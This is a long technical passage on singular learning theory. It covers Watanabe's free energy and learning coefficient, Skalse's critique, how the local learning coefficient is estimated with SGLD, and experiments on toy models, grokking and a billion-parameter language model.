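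The solution with more posterior probability isn't always the one that predicts better. Measured from B's minimum loss, the expected loss is 0.01 + 10/n for a learner confined to region A and 50/n for one confined to region B. These are equal at n = 4,000. Between 4,000 and 43,000 examples, B would predict better, yet A holds almost all of the posterior. This happens because free energy is a running total of the losses from predicting each example in turn. B predicts worse than A up to 4,000 examples, and its total stays higher than A's until about 43,000. Watanabe notes in both reviews that the model and prior with the lowest free energy generally differ from those with the lowest generalisation loss.

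### What the theorems cover

Under certain conditions, Watanabe's theorems support the claims that the posterior favours low λ among solutions with equal loss and that the averaged prediction has error λ/n. They do not imply that a single trained network with a low λ will generalise well, although people often treat the three claims as one.

The preference for low λ at equal loss holds as n goes to infinity if the competing solutions give the same distribution. If they give different distributions with the same population loss, their total training losses will differ by chance by an amount proportional to √n. That eventually exceeds any multiple of log n, so chance determines which solution the posterior favours. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) shows that the expected free energy then has an extra term, −μ√n with μ positive.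 For example, if a coin is fair but the model allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, both options are equally wrong, but the data from n tosses will usually fit one better than the other. In this case μ is about 0.16.

This can happen only when the model cannot represent the truth, which is presumably normal for networks trained on photographs or text. If all the best parameters still give the same distribution and the variance condition holds, the free energy formula still holds, as Watanabe showed in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). K(w₀) is then above zero, and λ describes the volume of parameters whose K is close to K(w₀). The expected error of the averaged prediction becomes K(w₀) + λ/n. More data reduces only the second term, so a low λ does not help if the best available function is poor.

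If the model can represent the truth, predicting with a single parameter vector w drawn at random from the posterior gives an expected error of (λ + ν)/n. Here ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log probabilities of the training examples vary across the posterior. In a regular model that can represent the truth, ν is d/2, so a random draw has twice the error of the averaged prediction. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) uses a related result of Watanabe's, the equation of state, which links these errors to training losses. This equation implies that the expected gap between test and training loss is 2ν/n, both for the averaged prediction and for a random draw. The gap that practitioners usually call overfitting therefore depends on ν, not on λ alone.

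Training normally aims for a parameter that fits the data well, which is also different from drawing one at random. Suppose the data are n measurements of an unknown mean with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the model sets the mean to w³, and the true mean is 0. Then K = w⁶/2 and λ = 1/6, so the averaged prediction has an expected error of about 1/(6n). The best-fitting w makes w³ equal to the sample mean, which gives an expected error of 1/(2n), three times as large. The best fit would have the same expected error if the parameter were the mean itself, so the low λ does not reduce the best fit's error.

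The averaged prediction does better in this example because of the prior. If w is uniform between −1 and 1, half of the prior probability falls on means within 1/8 of the true mean, which is zero. If the true mean were 1/2, λ would be 1/2 and the advantage would disappear. It would also disappear under the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior that does not depend on how the parameters are written down. Watanabe notes that this prior is zero at singularities and makes λ at least d/2.

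A low local coefficient does not guarantee a low loss either, since w* need not be a global minimum. A network stuck at a poor local minimum, where it gives the same answer for every image, could have a very low coefficient.

### Skalse's objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse (2023) accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalise. With limited data, many functions fit equally well, so a learner's success depends on which it favours. For a Bayesian learner, this depends on the prior over parameters and the map from parameters to functions. Since the theorems hold for almost any prior and map, including bad ones, Skalse argues that they cannot explain why neural networks in particular do well. He calls the λ/n result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it implies good predictions only relative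 to the prior built into the learner.

One of his targets was a slogan from an earlier post by Hoogland: "Complex Singularities⟺Fewer Parameters⟺Simpler Functions⟺Better Generalization". To break the link between low λ and simple functions, Skalse proposed a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Skalse claims that a learner given the single data point (1, 1) will be biased towards x⁴, because x⁴ leaves more parameters free to move and so has the lowest learning coefficient. That function is more complicated than the constant function f(x) = 1, which seems the simplest fit.

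The calculation is not quite right. Once there are enough different inputs to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, however many parameters are multiplied to form it. So λ is 5/2 whether the truth is x⁴ or 1. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. This still lowers the free energy for x⁴ by 4 log log n, or about 9 at 10,000 examples, so the bias is in the direction Skalse describes. His point holds for λ itself in the smaller model f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, where λ is 2/3 when the truth is x⁴ and 1 when the truth is the constant 1.

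In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected to the claim that the theory ignores the prior and the map. He is right that both enter the definition of λ, as does the true distribution, and this is why λ differs between architectures. But it doesn't answer Skalse's main question of why a neural network's λ should be low for the functions that occur in real data.

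Murfet split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than the BIC would favour can generalise at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, provided that its assumptions about large n, Bayesian learning and relatively finite variance are good enough in practice. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on natural data. Murfet agreed that the theory has no deep answer to this, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

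They still disagreed about how much the theory contributes. Murfet argued that it reduces the open question to the more precise one of why the best achievable loss, λ and ν are all low for networks on natural data. He also denied that λ should match Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the model, whereas λ measures the complexity of representing a distribution with a particular model's parameters. He saw more immediate value in using the theory to study how structure emerges during training, which Skalse also found promising.

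Another reply called the polynomial pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere in parameter space. In a ReLU network with one input, by contrast, when two neighbouring linear pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function. Simpler functions have more freedom of this kind. Skalse agreed that his example was artificial and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he argued that this link is an extra assumption about networks and does not follow from Watanabe's general theorems.

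Part of that assumption can be proved for some networks. One participant pointed out that if a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit and therefore a lower λ than if fitting the data required all four. The exact results for linear and tanh networks show the same pattern. Skalse asked whether this simply assumes that the networks' bias matches the world. It does assume that small networks describe real data well, which no theorem about parameter space can establish.

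Skalse's explanation has a similar gap. He argues that random parameters are exponentially more likely to give a simple function than a complicated one, and that training behaves roughly like picking at random among the parameters that fit the training data. A participant replied that any map from parameters to functions with a short description gives very complicated functions little prior probability, including polynomial fitting, Skalse's example of poor generalisation. Skalse therefore has to show that neural networks give high probability to the useful simple functions, not just that they are biased against complexity.

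Murfet accepted that some popular accounts had misled readers, but the stronger claim still appears. According to the summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

### Programs as points in a loss landscape

Simplicity is easier to discuss for computer programs than for networks, because a program has visible parts. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) studies how those parts affect the loss landscape. The learner receives example inputs with yes-or-no answers and must infer a program that produces those answers. The programs are Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. All the candidates use the same symbols and internal states, so their codes are equally long. A universal machine runs each program by repeatedly consulting its code on a description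 tape.

Murfet and Troiani make the parameter space continuous by letting each entry of the code be a probability distribution over symbols. The universal machine samples a new symbol each time it reads an entry, so it sometimes misreads the program. An ordinary program is a point where every entry gives probability 1 to a single symbol. The loss is an analytic function of these probabilities, and programs that give the right answer on every input are among its global minima.

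The shape of the loss around a correct program depends on which misreadings change the answer. For each entry i and input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry makes the final answer wrong. Murfet and Troiani replace K with a polynomial H that has the same relevant geometry, and prove that at the program's code

½ · ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x)

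If a program handles two kinds of input with separate parts of its code, no input is sensitive to errors in both parts, so the product is always zero and the Hessian splits into separate blocks. If the effects of misreading different entries are linearly dependent, the Hessian has no inverse and the program is a degenerate point. Murfet and Troiani claim that this is typical, and work through the example of a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A.

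Higher derivatives depend on combinations of several misreadings in the same way, which connects λ to error correction. If the program still gives the right answer after any k misreadings, every term of H below order 2(k + 1) vanishes, so with d parameters λ is at most d/(2(k + 1)). Tolerating one error halves the bound, from d/2 to d/4.

Two programs can therefore compute the same function and have different learning coefficients. Their losses are equal on any dataset, so the preference for low λ is a theorem in this case. If one program's λ is lower by 2, the posterior odds in its favour grow roughly as n², a factor of a million at 1,000 examples. Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian inference can distinguish between algorithms as well as between functions. All the codes have the same length, so the simplicity that Bayesian inference rewards here is tolerance of errors in the code.

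This gives λ a concrete meaning based on how a program works, which the polynomial example lacks. But the result concerns noisy Turing machines with one chosen encoding, and Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that there is no general definition of a program's internal structure to test it against. They support the connection with worked examples. Applying it to neural networks would require showing that a trained network's parameters respond to small changes in a similar way. Skalse's question would also remain, which here is whether error-tolerant programs are the ones that match real data.

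## Estimating the learning coefficient of a trained network

The free energy formula can be used to measure λ without knowing K. Near a trained solution w*, the free energy is about n Lₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n, so subtracting the first term and dividing by log n would give the local learning coefficient. But computing the free energy requires integrating over all the parameters near w*, which is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. Averaging the loss over random samples of parameters is easier. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) replaces the integral with such an average, and Lau and colleagues used it to build the standard estimator of the local coefficient.

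### From an integral to an average

WBIC uses a tempered posterior, which weights each parameter w in proportion to φ(w) · exp(−nβLₙ(w)), where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and a smaller β lets samples spread to parameters with higher loss.

Let F(β) be minus the logarithm of the integral of these weights. Then F(0) = 0, F(1) is the free energy, and the derivative of F at any β is the average of nLₙ over the tempered posterior. This average therefore equals the free energy at some β between 0 and 1. Watanabe proved that at β = 1/log n, the two agree up to and including the λ log n term.

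The volume formula shows how λ enters the average. Suppose there is no sampling noise and m = 1. The parameters whose loss exceeds that of w* by between t and t + dt have a volume proportional to t^(λ−1) dt, and each has weight exp(−nβt). The average excess loss is then

∫ t · t^(λ−1) e^(−nβt) dt / ∫ t^(λ−1) e^(−nβt) dt = λ/(nβ)

Multiplying by nβ recovers λ, which gives the estimator:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · [ average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*) ], with β = 1/log n

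For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nβ is about 4,600. If the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.01 higher than the loss at w*, then λ̂ is about 46.

If training losses had no noise, any β would work as long as nβ is large. Real training losses are noisy, so β has to be small. At β = 1, the error formulas for a random draw from the posterior imply that the same average, measured from the true optimum, would give λ − ν, where ν is the singular fluctuation. This difference is zero in a regular model that can represent the truth. At β = 1/log n, the samples have higher losses, so the noise matters less. λ̂ still has a random error of order √(λ/log n), and increasing n from 10,000 to 100 million examples reduces this error only by a factor of √2.

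Multiplicity causes another error. For K = a²b² on the square used earlier, λ is 1/2, but the average gives 0.41 at nβ = 10,000, which corresponds to about 117,000 examples.

### Keeping the samples near the solution

A sampler that moves freely will leave w* for other solutions, so the average would no longer describe the trained network. Confining it to a small ball is awkward in practice. Lau and colleagues instead replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on w*, which makes the weight of each parameter proportional to

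exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

The localisation strength γ sets how strongly this term keeps the samples near w*. The WBIC argument still applies to this posterior, but Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the posterior's coefficient equals λ(w*), under conditions on γ that they leave to future work.

A quadratic loss shows what γ does to the estimate. A direction with curvature μ should contribute 1/2 to λ whenever μ is positive. With the Gaussian term it contributes

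½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

With nβ = 4,600 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.49, one with curvature 0.02 contributes 0.24, and one with curvature 0.001 contributes 0.02. The estimate is therefore a soft count of directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ).

If γ is so large that the loss hardly affects the samples, they come from a fixed Gaussian, and the average rise in loss is roughly the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues divided by 2γ. This is a conventional sharpness measure. The estimate can reflect other features of the landscape only if the samples spread further along flat directions than along steep ones.

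The Gaussian term also depends on how the network is parameterised, although λ does not. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not change the estimate if the sampler uses suitable preconditioning, which adjusts its step size separately for different parameters.

### The sampling algorithm

Traditional samplers compute the gradient over the entire training set at every step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses a small batch instead, so a step costs about as much as an ordinary training step. The procedure is:

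1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a batch of training examples. Compute its loss at w and the gradient g of that loss, and save the loss.
3. Replace w by w − (η/2)·[nβg + γ(w − w*)] + √η·ξ, where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for every parameter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen chain length.
5. Discard the losses from the first part of the chain, average the rest, subtract Lₙ(w*) and multiply by nβ.

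Without the random term, this would be gradient descent with a pull back towards w*. The noise keeps pushing the parameters uphill, and if the steps are small enough, the chain samples approximately from the localised posterior.

The step size η must be small enough for the steepest directions. For a quadratic loss, the sampler inflates the variance along a direction of curvature μ by a factor of 1/(1 − ηk/4), where k = nβμ + γ, and it diverges when ηk exceeds 4. With the values above and a steepest curvature of 10, a step size of 0.000004 makes that direction's contribution about 5% too high, and 0.00002 makes it 30% too high.

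The chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and takes time to spread out, especially along flatter directions when the steps are small. With the smaller of those step sizes, the steepest direction reaches 95% of its final contribution after about 15 steps, but a direction with curvature 0.02 takes about 3,900. A chain that stops too soon therefore gives too low an estimate. The burn-in, the discarded part of the chain, is meant to cover the time the chain takes to spread out.

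A larger batch requires more computation per step but reduces the noise in the gradient. Gradient noise adds to the noise that the algorithm includes by design, so it spreads the samples more widely. Batch noise in the saved losses matters less because it averages out over a long chain.

### Negative estimates

The estimate λ̂ is often negative, although the true coefficient never is. This happens when w* is not a minimum of the training loss, because the sampler then moves to parameters with lower loss than its starting point. Take a single parameter with loss ½(w − b)² and start the chain at w = 0. With nβ = 4,600 and γ = 100, the estimate should be 0.49 if b = 0. It falls to zero at b = 0.015 and to about −23 at b = 0.1. In a network with millions of parameters, many small displacements like this can easily outweigh the quantity being estimated.

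A negative estimate is easy to recognise as wrong, but a moderate displacement can lower the estimate while leaving it positive. A network that has not finished training may then look more degenerate than it is. This matters for studies that track λ̂ during training, since most of the checkpoints they use are not minima.

### Comparison with known values

Using batches removes the mathematical guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution, so the estimator has to be checked by experiment. Furman and Lau note that the original evidence was limited. It consisted of correct values for models with two parameters, and low variation between runs for models with about two million.

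Furman and Lau first compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses the whole training set and rejects some proposed moves to correct for the step size. They used a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, and generated its training data from a network of the same form. With 100 to 100,000 training examples, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates, so batch noise did little harm here. SGLD was also much faster on the larger datasets. The comparison might not reveal chains that were too short, because both methods used the same small step size.

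The larger test used deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact global coefficient. Furman and Lau chose the number of layers and their widths at random, producing networks of up to 100 million parameters. They sampled around a randomly generated solution that reproduced the true function exactly. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across several orders of magnitude. However, SGLD estimates the local coefficient, which can be higher than the global one. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close at a random solution but did not prove it.

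Lau and colleagues report similar accuracy when gradient descent has to find the solution first. This addresses the worry that the estimator uses the same training data to choose w* and to measure the loss around it.

These results show that SGLD can recover λ in very large models, but linear networks are an easy case for two reasons. First, the model can represent the true function exactly, so Watanabe's variance condition holds automatically. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is reasonable for real data. Second, SGLD can start from the exact solution, whereas a language model normally stops training well before it reaches a minimum.

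For nonlinear networks, there are no known coefficients to calibrate the estimates against. Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and recommend interpreting only relative values. They compare networks that differ in only one training setting, such as the learning rate. Work on small transformers likewise follows the estimate through training rather than interpreting a single value. Comparisons are safer because an error that affects all the networks equally does not change their order, but they remain vulnerable to errors that differ between networks, such as when one checkpoint is further from a minimum than another.

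### An estimator without a baseline

At a checkpoint that is not a minimum, it is unclear which loss to subtract. Toru Imai's alternative from 2019 avoids the subtraction by using the variance of the loss. In the noiseless calculation above, the excess loss has variance λ/(nβ)², so

λ̂ = (nβ)² · variance of Lₙ(w) over the samples

Adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance, so no baseline is needed. But the saved losses come from batches, so their variance includes the random differences between batches. These differences no longer average out, and the formula multiplies their contribution by (nβ)².

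*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) removes the batch noise's contribution to the variance. At each sampled w, the method computes the loss on N independent batches. The parameters are the same for all N losses, so the losses differ only because of batch noise. Their variance divided by N therefore estimates the noise variance left in their mean. The method averages this estimate over the chain and subtracts it from the variance of the means. The result is an unbiased estimate of how much the full loss varied along the chain, even if the chain has not converged.

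Cai applied the method to five training runs of a small network on MNIST. After 40 passes through the data, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Between passes 40 and 100, the uncorrected value fell in every run, whereas the corrected value reached a low point in the middle of training and then rose. Across four localisation strengths, the corrected value fell and later rose in 19 of 20 cases.

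This does not show that the networks became more degenerate and then less so, because a change in slope can look like a change in λ. If the loss is linear with gradient g, the variance formula gives (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, while the usual estimator gives the negative of that. The correction also does not remove any bias in the SGLD chain itself, and Cai treats the result as a measurement at one scale that equals λ only under much stronger conditions.

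### A billion-parameter language model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the estimator on Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 published training checkpoints. The model had to predict which type of bracket closes next in a string of nested brackets. The final checkpoint ranked the correct closing bracket first 59.5% of the time. A known algorithm solves this task, so they could check whether the model represents the quantities that the algorithm requires.

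One such quantity is the distance back to the most recent bracket that is still open. Ji and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict this distance. Over training, the share of variance that the probe explained rose from 3% to 68%. They ran SGLD separately on each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feedforward blocks), changing only that component's parameters. For each component, they calculated the rank correlation across checkpoints between the SGLD result and the probe's success. The table gives the medians, with other measurements for comparison.

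| Measurement | All checkpoints | Time trend removed | Changes between neighbouring checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD result | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fisher information of the model | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Effect of removing the component | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The first column strongly favours SGLD, but quantities that both rise over training will correlate even if they are unrelated. Removing the time trend reduces this problem, and SGLD still does best. The last column tests more strictly whether the SGLD result changes when the structure forms, and there the association almost disappears. Neighbouring checkpoints differ little and both measurements are noisy, so a weak real connection could be hard to see. Still, these results do not support using the estimator to date the formation of a particular structure.

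Another problem, which Ji and colleagues report, is that their SGLD chains left the neighbourhood of the trained parameters. They therefore treat the results as responses to large perturbations, not as local learning coefficients. They set nβ to only 1.77 and γ to between 0.012 and 0.1. At these values the noise in a typical step was about 100,000 times larger than the contribution of the loss gradient. In a sample of 24 conditions, the parameters moved by a median of nearly five times the typical size of a weight.

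For the whole model at its final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to an average of 10.56 during sampling. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give 10.83. The sampling chain had therefore left the model barely better than uniform guessing on these tokens, and the estimate depended largely on how good the model had been before. Across checkpoints, the full-model estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with the original loss. For single components, the original loss affected the estimate less, but weight size also mattered. Controlling for weight size, time and the original loss reduced the association from 0.60 to 0.46.

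More conventional settings did not solve the problem. The table compares the results after 160 steps for the main settings and three others.

| Settings | Median movement, in typical weight sizes | Loss of the full model (1.38 before sampling) |
|---|---|---|
| Main study: nβ = 1.77, γ up to 0.1 | 4.76 | 10.56 |
| nβ = 636, γ = 100, step size 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0.81 |
| nβ = 636, γ = 100, step size 0.0001 | 6.88 | 3.42 |
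| γ = 1,000,000, step size 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 1.41 |

The loss of the full model fell below its starting value when nβ was at its standard value of n/log n and the step size was the smaller of the two conventional ones. The checkpoint was not a minimum for this task, so SGLD trained the model on brackets and moved its weights far from the checkpoint. Most of the estimates were negative, with a median of −172. Only the last setting kept the chains near the checkpoint, but there the loss had almost no influence on the samples. Ji and colleagues conclude that, at this scale, tuning γ cannot keep the chain local and still let it follow the loss landscape.

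They therefore used a different procedure for their main measurements, drawing random displacements directly and keeping only those that barely changed the model's predictions. Instead of the training loss, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum and rules out negative values.

Inside this region the loss landscape was almost perfectly quadratic. For displacements of 2.5% of the typical weight size, the average rise in loss matched the prediction from second derivatives to within 0.04%. At the final checkpoint, one version of the local estimate ranked the 144 components in almost the same order as the trace of the Fisher information matrix (rank correlation 0.997). The estimator provided almost no information beyond curvature in this region, although the argument for using the learning coefficient is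 that it captures what second derivatives miss.

The local estimates did not settle on a value of λ either. A learning coefficient should appear as a plateau, where raising nβ no longer changes the estimate. Ji and colleagues calculated the quadratic part of the estimate over a wide range of nβ and found no plateau. In the middle of that range, each tenfold increase in nβ multiplied the quadratic part by about four, because more of the weakly curved directions began to contribute to it.

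The ranking of components was less sensitive to such choices. Doubling or halving nβ or the size of the displacements left it almost unchanged in a panel of 18 components. Removing a component also tended to matter more when its estimate was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Changing how the displacements were scaled raised these correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. Even a ranking is therefore meaningful only for a stated dataset and way of perturbing the weights.

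## Experiments on the learning coefficient and generalisation

An estimate of λ could be useful even if its absolute value is wrong, as long as it distinguishes networks that generalise from those that do not. Most experiments test this by tracking the estimate during training. It could be used to predict generalisation if it changed before test performance did, or if it differed between runs that later turned out differently. If it changes only at the same time as test performance, it can be used to describe a transition but not to predict it.

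### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough for exact calculation. Researchers at Anthropic had introduced it in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each input is a list of six numbers. One of them, chosen at random, is uniform between 0 and 1, and the others are zero. The network compresses the list to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

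f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a 2×6 matrix, so each of its six columns is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. With the six biases in b, the network has 18 parameters. When two arrows point in similar directions, one feature adds to the other's output. Negative biases reduce this interference, and the ReLU sets anything below zero to zero. Good solutions therefore spread the arrows out. Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the population loss, where its gradient is zero, and calculated λ for three of these polygons.

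| Solution | What happens to the sixth feature | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | The network ignores it | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | The network always guesses its average | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | It has its own arrow | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Rotating all the arrows together never changes the function, which leaves 17 parameter directions that affect it and gives the hexagon λ = 17/2. In the plain pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the function, as long as the arrow stays short and the bias stays negative. This frees three more parameters and lowers λ by 3/2.

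For this model, the free energy formula implies that the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues used the loss and λ of each solution to calculate that this would happen at about 600 examples. They then sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and counted the corners of each sampled polygon. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples. They advise against reading much into the agreement below 400 examples, because many samples were hard to classify and the formula may not hold.

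Gradient descent moved between solutions differently from the posterior. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting some runs close to a four-cornered solution and 400 others from random posterior samples. The loss stayed for long periods near the values they had calculated for the critical points and dropped suddenly in between, and the estimate of λ rose as the loss fell. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon and then to the pentagon with a positive bias. Chen and colleagues never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior makes that shift well before the sample size reaches 1,000.

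They suggest that such regions may be too far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. They therefore propose only a one-way connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they observed and was inconclusive for two.

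In these runs, networks with higher λ have lower test loss. This agrees with the theory, because λ is only one part of the expected error. Measured as half the squared error, the pentagon's lower λ reduces the expected error by 1.5/1,000 = 0.0015 at n = 1,000 examples, while the hexagon's better fit reduces it by about 0.01. Comparing λ between two networks is therefore informative about generalisation only if their best achievable losses are nearly equal, or if λ/n is large compared with the difference between those losses.

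### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking seems to offer a comparison at equal training loss. A network that groks fits its training examples perfectly early on, does badly on other examples for a long time, and then fairly suddenly learns to get them right. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks. The usual example is addition modulo a prime p, which works like addition on a clock with p hours. With p = 53 there are 2,809 pairs of numbers, and the network might train on 40% of them.

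The training loss is near zero both before and after the jump, so singular learning theory suggests that the memorising solution has a higher λ than the generalising one, and that training eventually moves to the more degenerate of the two. This explanation uses the λ of the loss on the training pairs. The memorising network has a high loss on all pairs, so Watanabe's theorem about prediction error does not directly compare the two solutions.

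The first estimates for this task, made in 2023, fitted the account. For networks that generalised, the estimate grew linearly with p. The experimenters then replaced addition with a table of random answers, which a network can only memorise. For the random tables, the estimate grew roughly with p², as the number of table entries does, and was higher than for addition at comparable sizes. The quadratic pattern weakened above p = 25, where the networks had more trouble fitting the table. This experiment compared two tasks, whereas grokking is a move between two solutions of one task, so the experimenters also followed the estimate during training on addition. It tracked the loss on the held-out pairs, even though they calculated it from training pairs alone.

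Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tried to calculate λ for both kinds of solution. Their network has one layer of K hidden units, which square their input:

f(x) = V(Wᵀx)²

The input marks the two numbers with a list of 2p zeros and ones, and the output has one entry for each of the p possible answers. Each hidden unit therefore has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the function unchanged, so 3p − 1 directions per unit can affect it. If there is no other degeneracy and the network is not too wide,

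λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Cullen and colleagues use this formula for the late solution, after the hidden units have learned useful features. For the early, memorising solution, they assume a lazy regime, in which the incoming weights stay close to their random starting values and only the outgoing weights learn. In this regime, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 if K is larger than 2p − 1 but much smaller than p².

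Their main experiment uses p = 53 and K = 1,024. The lazy formula gives a λ between about 2,800 and 27,136, and the late formula gives 80,896. Under the simple account of grokking, the late value should be lower, but it is higher for every p and K they consider, because 3p − 1 is larger than p. The two values are not strictly comparable, since the lazy calculation leaves out the incoming weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may use fewer than K distinct units, which would lower the late value. It would fall below the upper lazy value only if the network used no more than about a third of its units.

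The late formula also overestimates λ for this task. No input contains two different first numbers, so some of the directions the formula counts cannot affect any answer. The full addition table has 2,809 inputs with 53 outputs each, so the loss depends on at most 148,877 output values. At the kind of solution the formula describes, λ is at most half of that, or about 74,400.

The experiments test only how the estimate scales. It grew linearly with both p and K, consistent with the late formula, but Cullen and colleagues interpret its absolute value only up to an unknown scale. The growth with K conflicts with the 2023 results, where tripling the number of parameters raised the estimate only slightly. The 2023 networks used a different activation function, but nobody has established whether that explains the disagreement.

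Cullen and colleagues then followed 100 training runs that differed only in their random seed. The average estimate of the learning coefficient rose to a peak and then declined, while training accuracy stayed close to 100% and accuracy on the held-out pairs rose sharply. Runs with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays showed similar curves. These results support the view that grokking moves a network to a more degenerate region, regardless of the values the closed formulas give.

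However, Cullen and colleagues also estimated an ordinary measure of curvature, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), and it closely tracked the λ estimate until the end of grokking. Both peaked before the networks began to generalise. They diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the λ estimate kept falling and the trace started to rise. The agreement is less surprising given the sampler's settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 5. At these values, a direction with curvature 0.17 counts only half as much as a very steep one, so the λ estimate partly measures curvature.

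The early peak is the result in these experiments that comes closest to forecasting generalisation. To use it as a forecast, researchers would need to set a rule for recognising the peak, apply the rule to unfinished runs, and check whether it also detects a peak in runs that never generalise. The peak would also have to predict generalisation better than the Hessian trace, which is easier to interpret because it needs no sampler.

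Cullen and colleagues also connect λ to the severity of grokking, which they define as the gap between training and held-out accuracy, averaged over the whole run. Runs that end below 95% held-out accuracy receive a severity of zero, the same as a network that generalises immediately. Higher learning rates reduced both the severity and the peak of the λ estimate. This does not establish that a lower peak shortens the delay before generalisation, because larger steps might take a network through every stage faster. Cullen and colleagues call the connection interpretive. A better test would compare the peak with the delay across runs that share a learning rate.

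### Free energy and the timing of grokking

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the free energy determines how long grokking takes. The hypothesis comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Let ΔF be the free energy of the memorising network minus that of the generalising one, with each approximated by n times the training loss plus λ log n. Lakkapragada's formula is

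time to grok ∝ exp(β_eff · ΔF)

where β_eff is a constant that depends on training settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the time tended to fall as ΔF rose, but the fit had a low R². Lakkapragada counts this as support for the hypothesis. With ΔF defined as above and β_eff positive, however, the formula implies that the logarithm of the time should rise with ΔF, so it is unclear which result would have counted against the hypothesis.

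Even a close fit could not have been used for forecasting, because calculating ΔF requires the value of λ after the network has grokked. The comparison with chemistry is also incomplete. A reaction's speed depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, which the difference between the states' energies does not determine. Lakkapragada leaves the measurement of such barriers to future work. It would have been more useful to test whether the networks that grokked differed beforehand from the 332 others, but the experiment estimated λ only for those that grokked.

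A second test used 60 copies of the toy model of superposition. This time the slope was upward, but a cruder method for detecting transitions had given a downward slope, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

### Stages in small transformers

In arithmetic tasks, researchers know in advance which transition to look for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could use λ to find transitions that nobody had specified. They trained two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One had about 3 million parameters and predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. Its two layers consisted only of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens.

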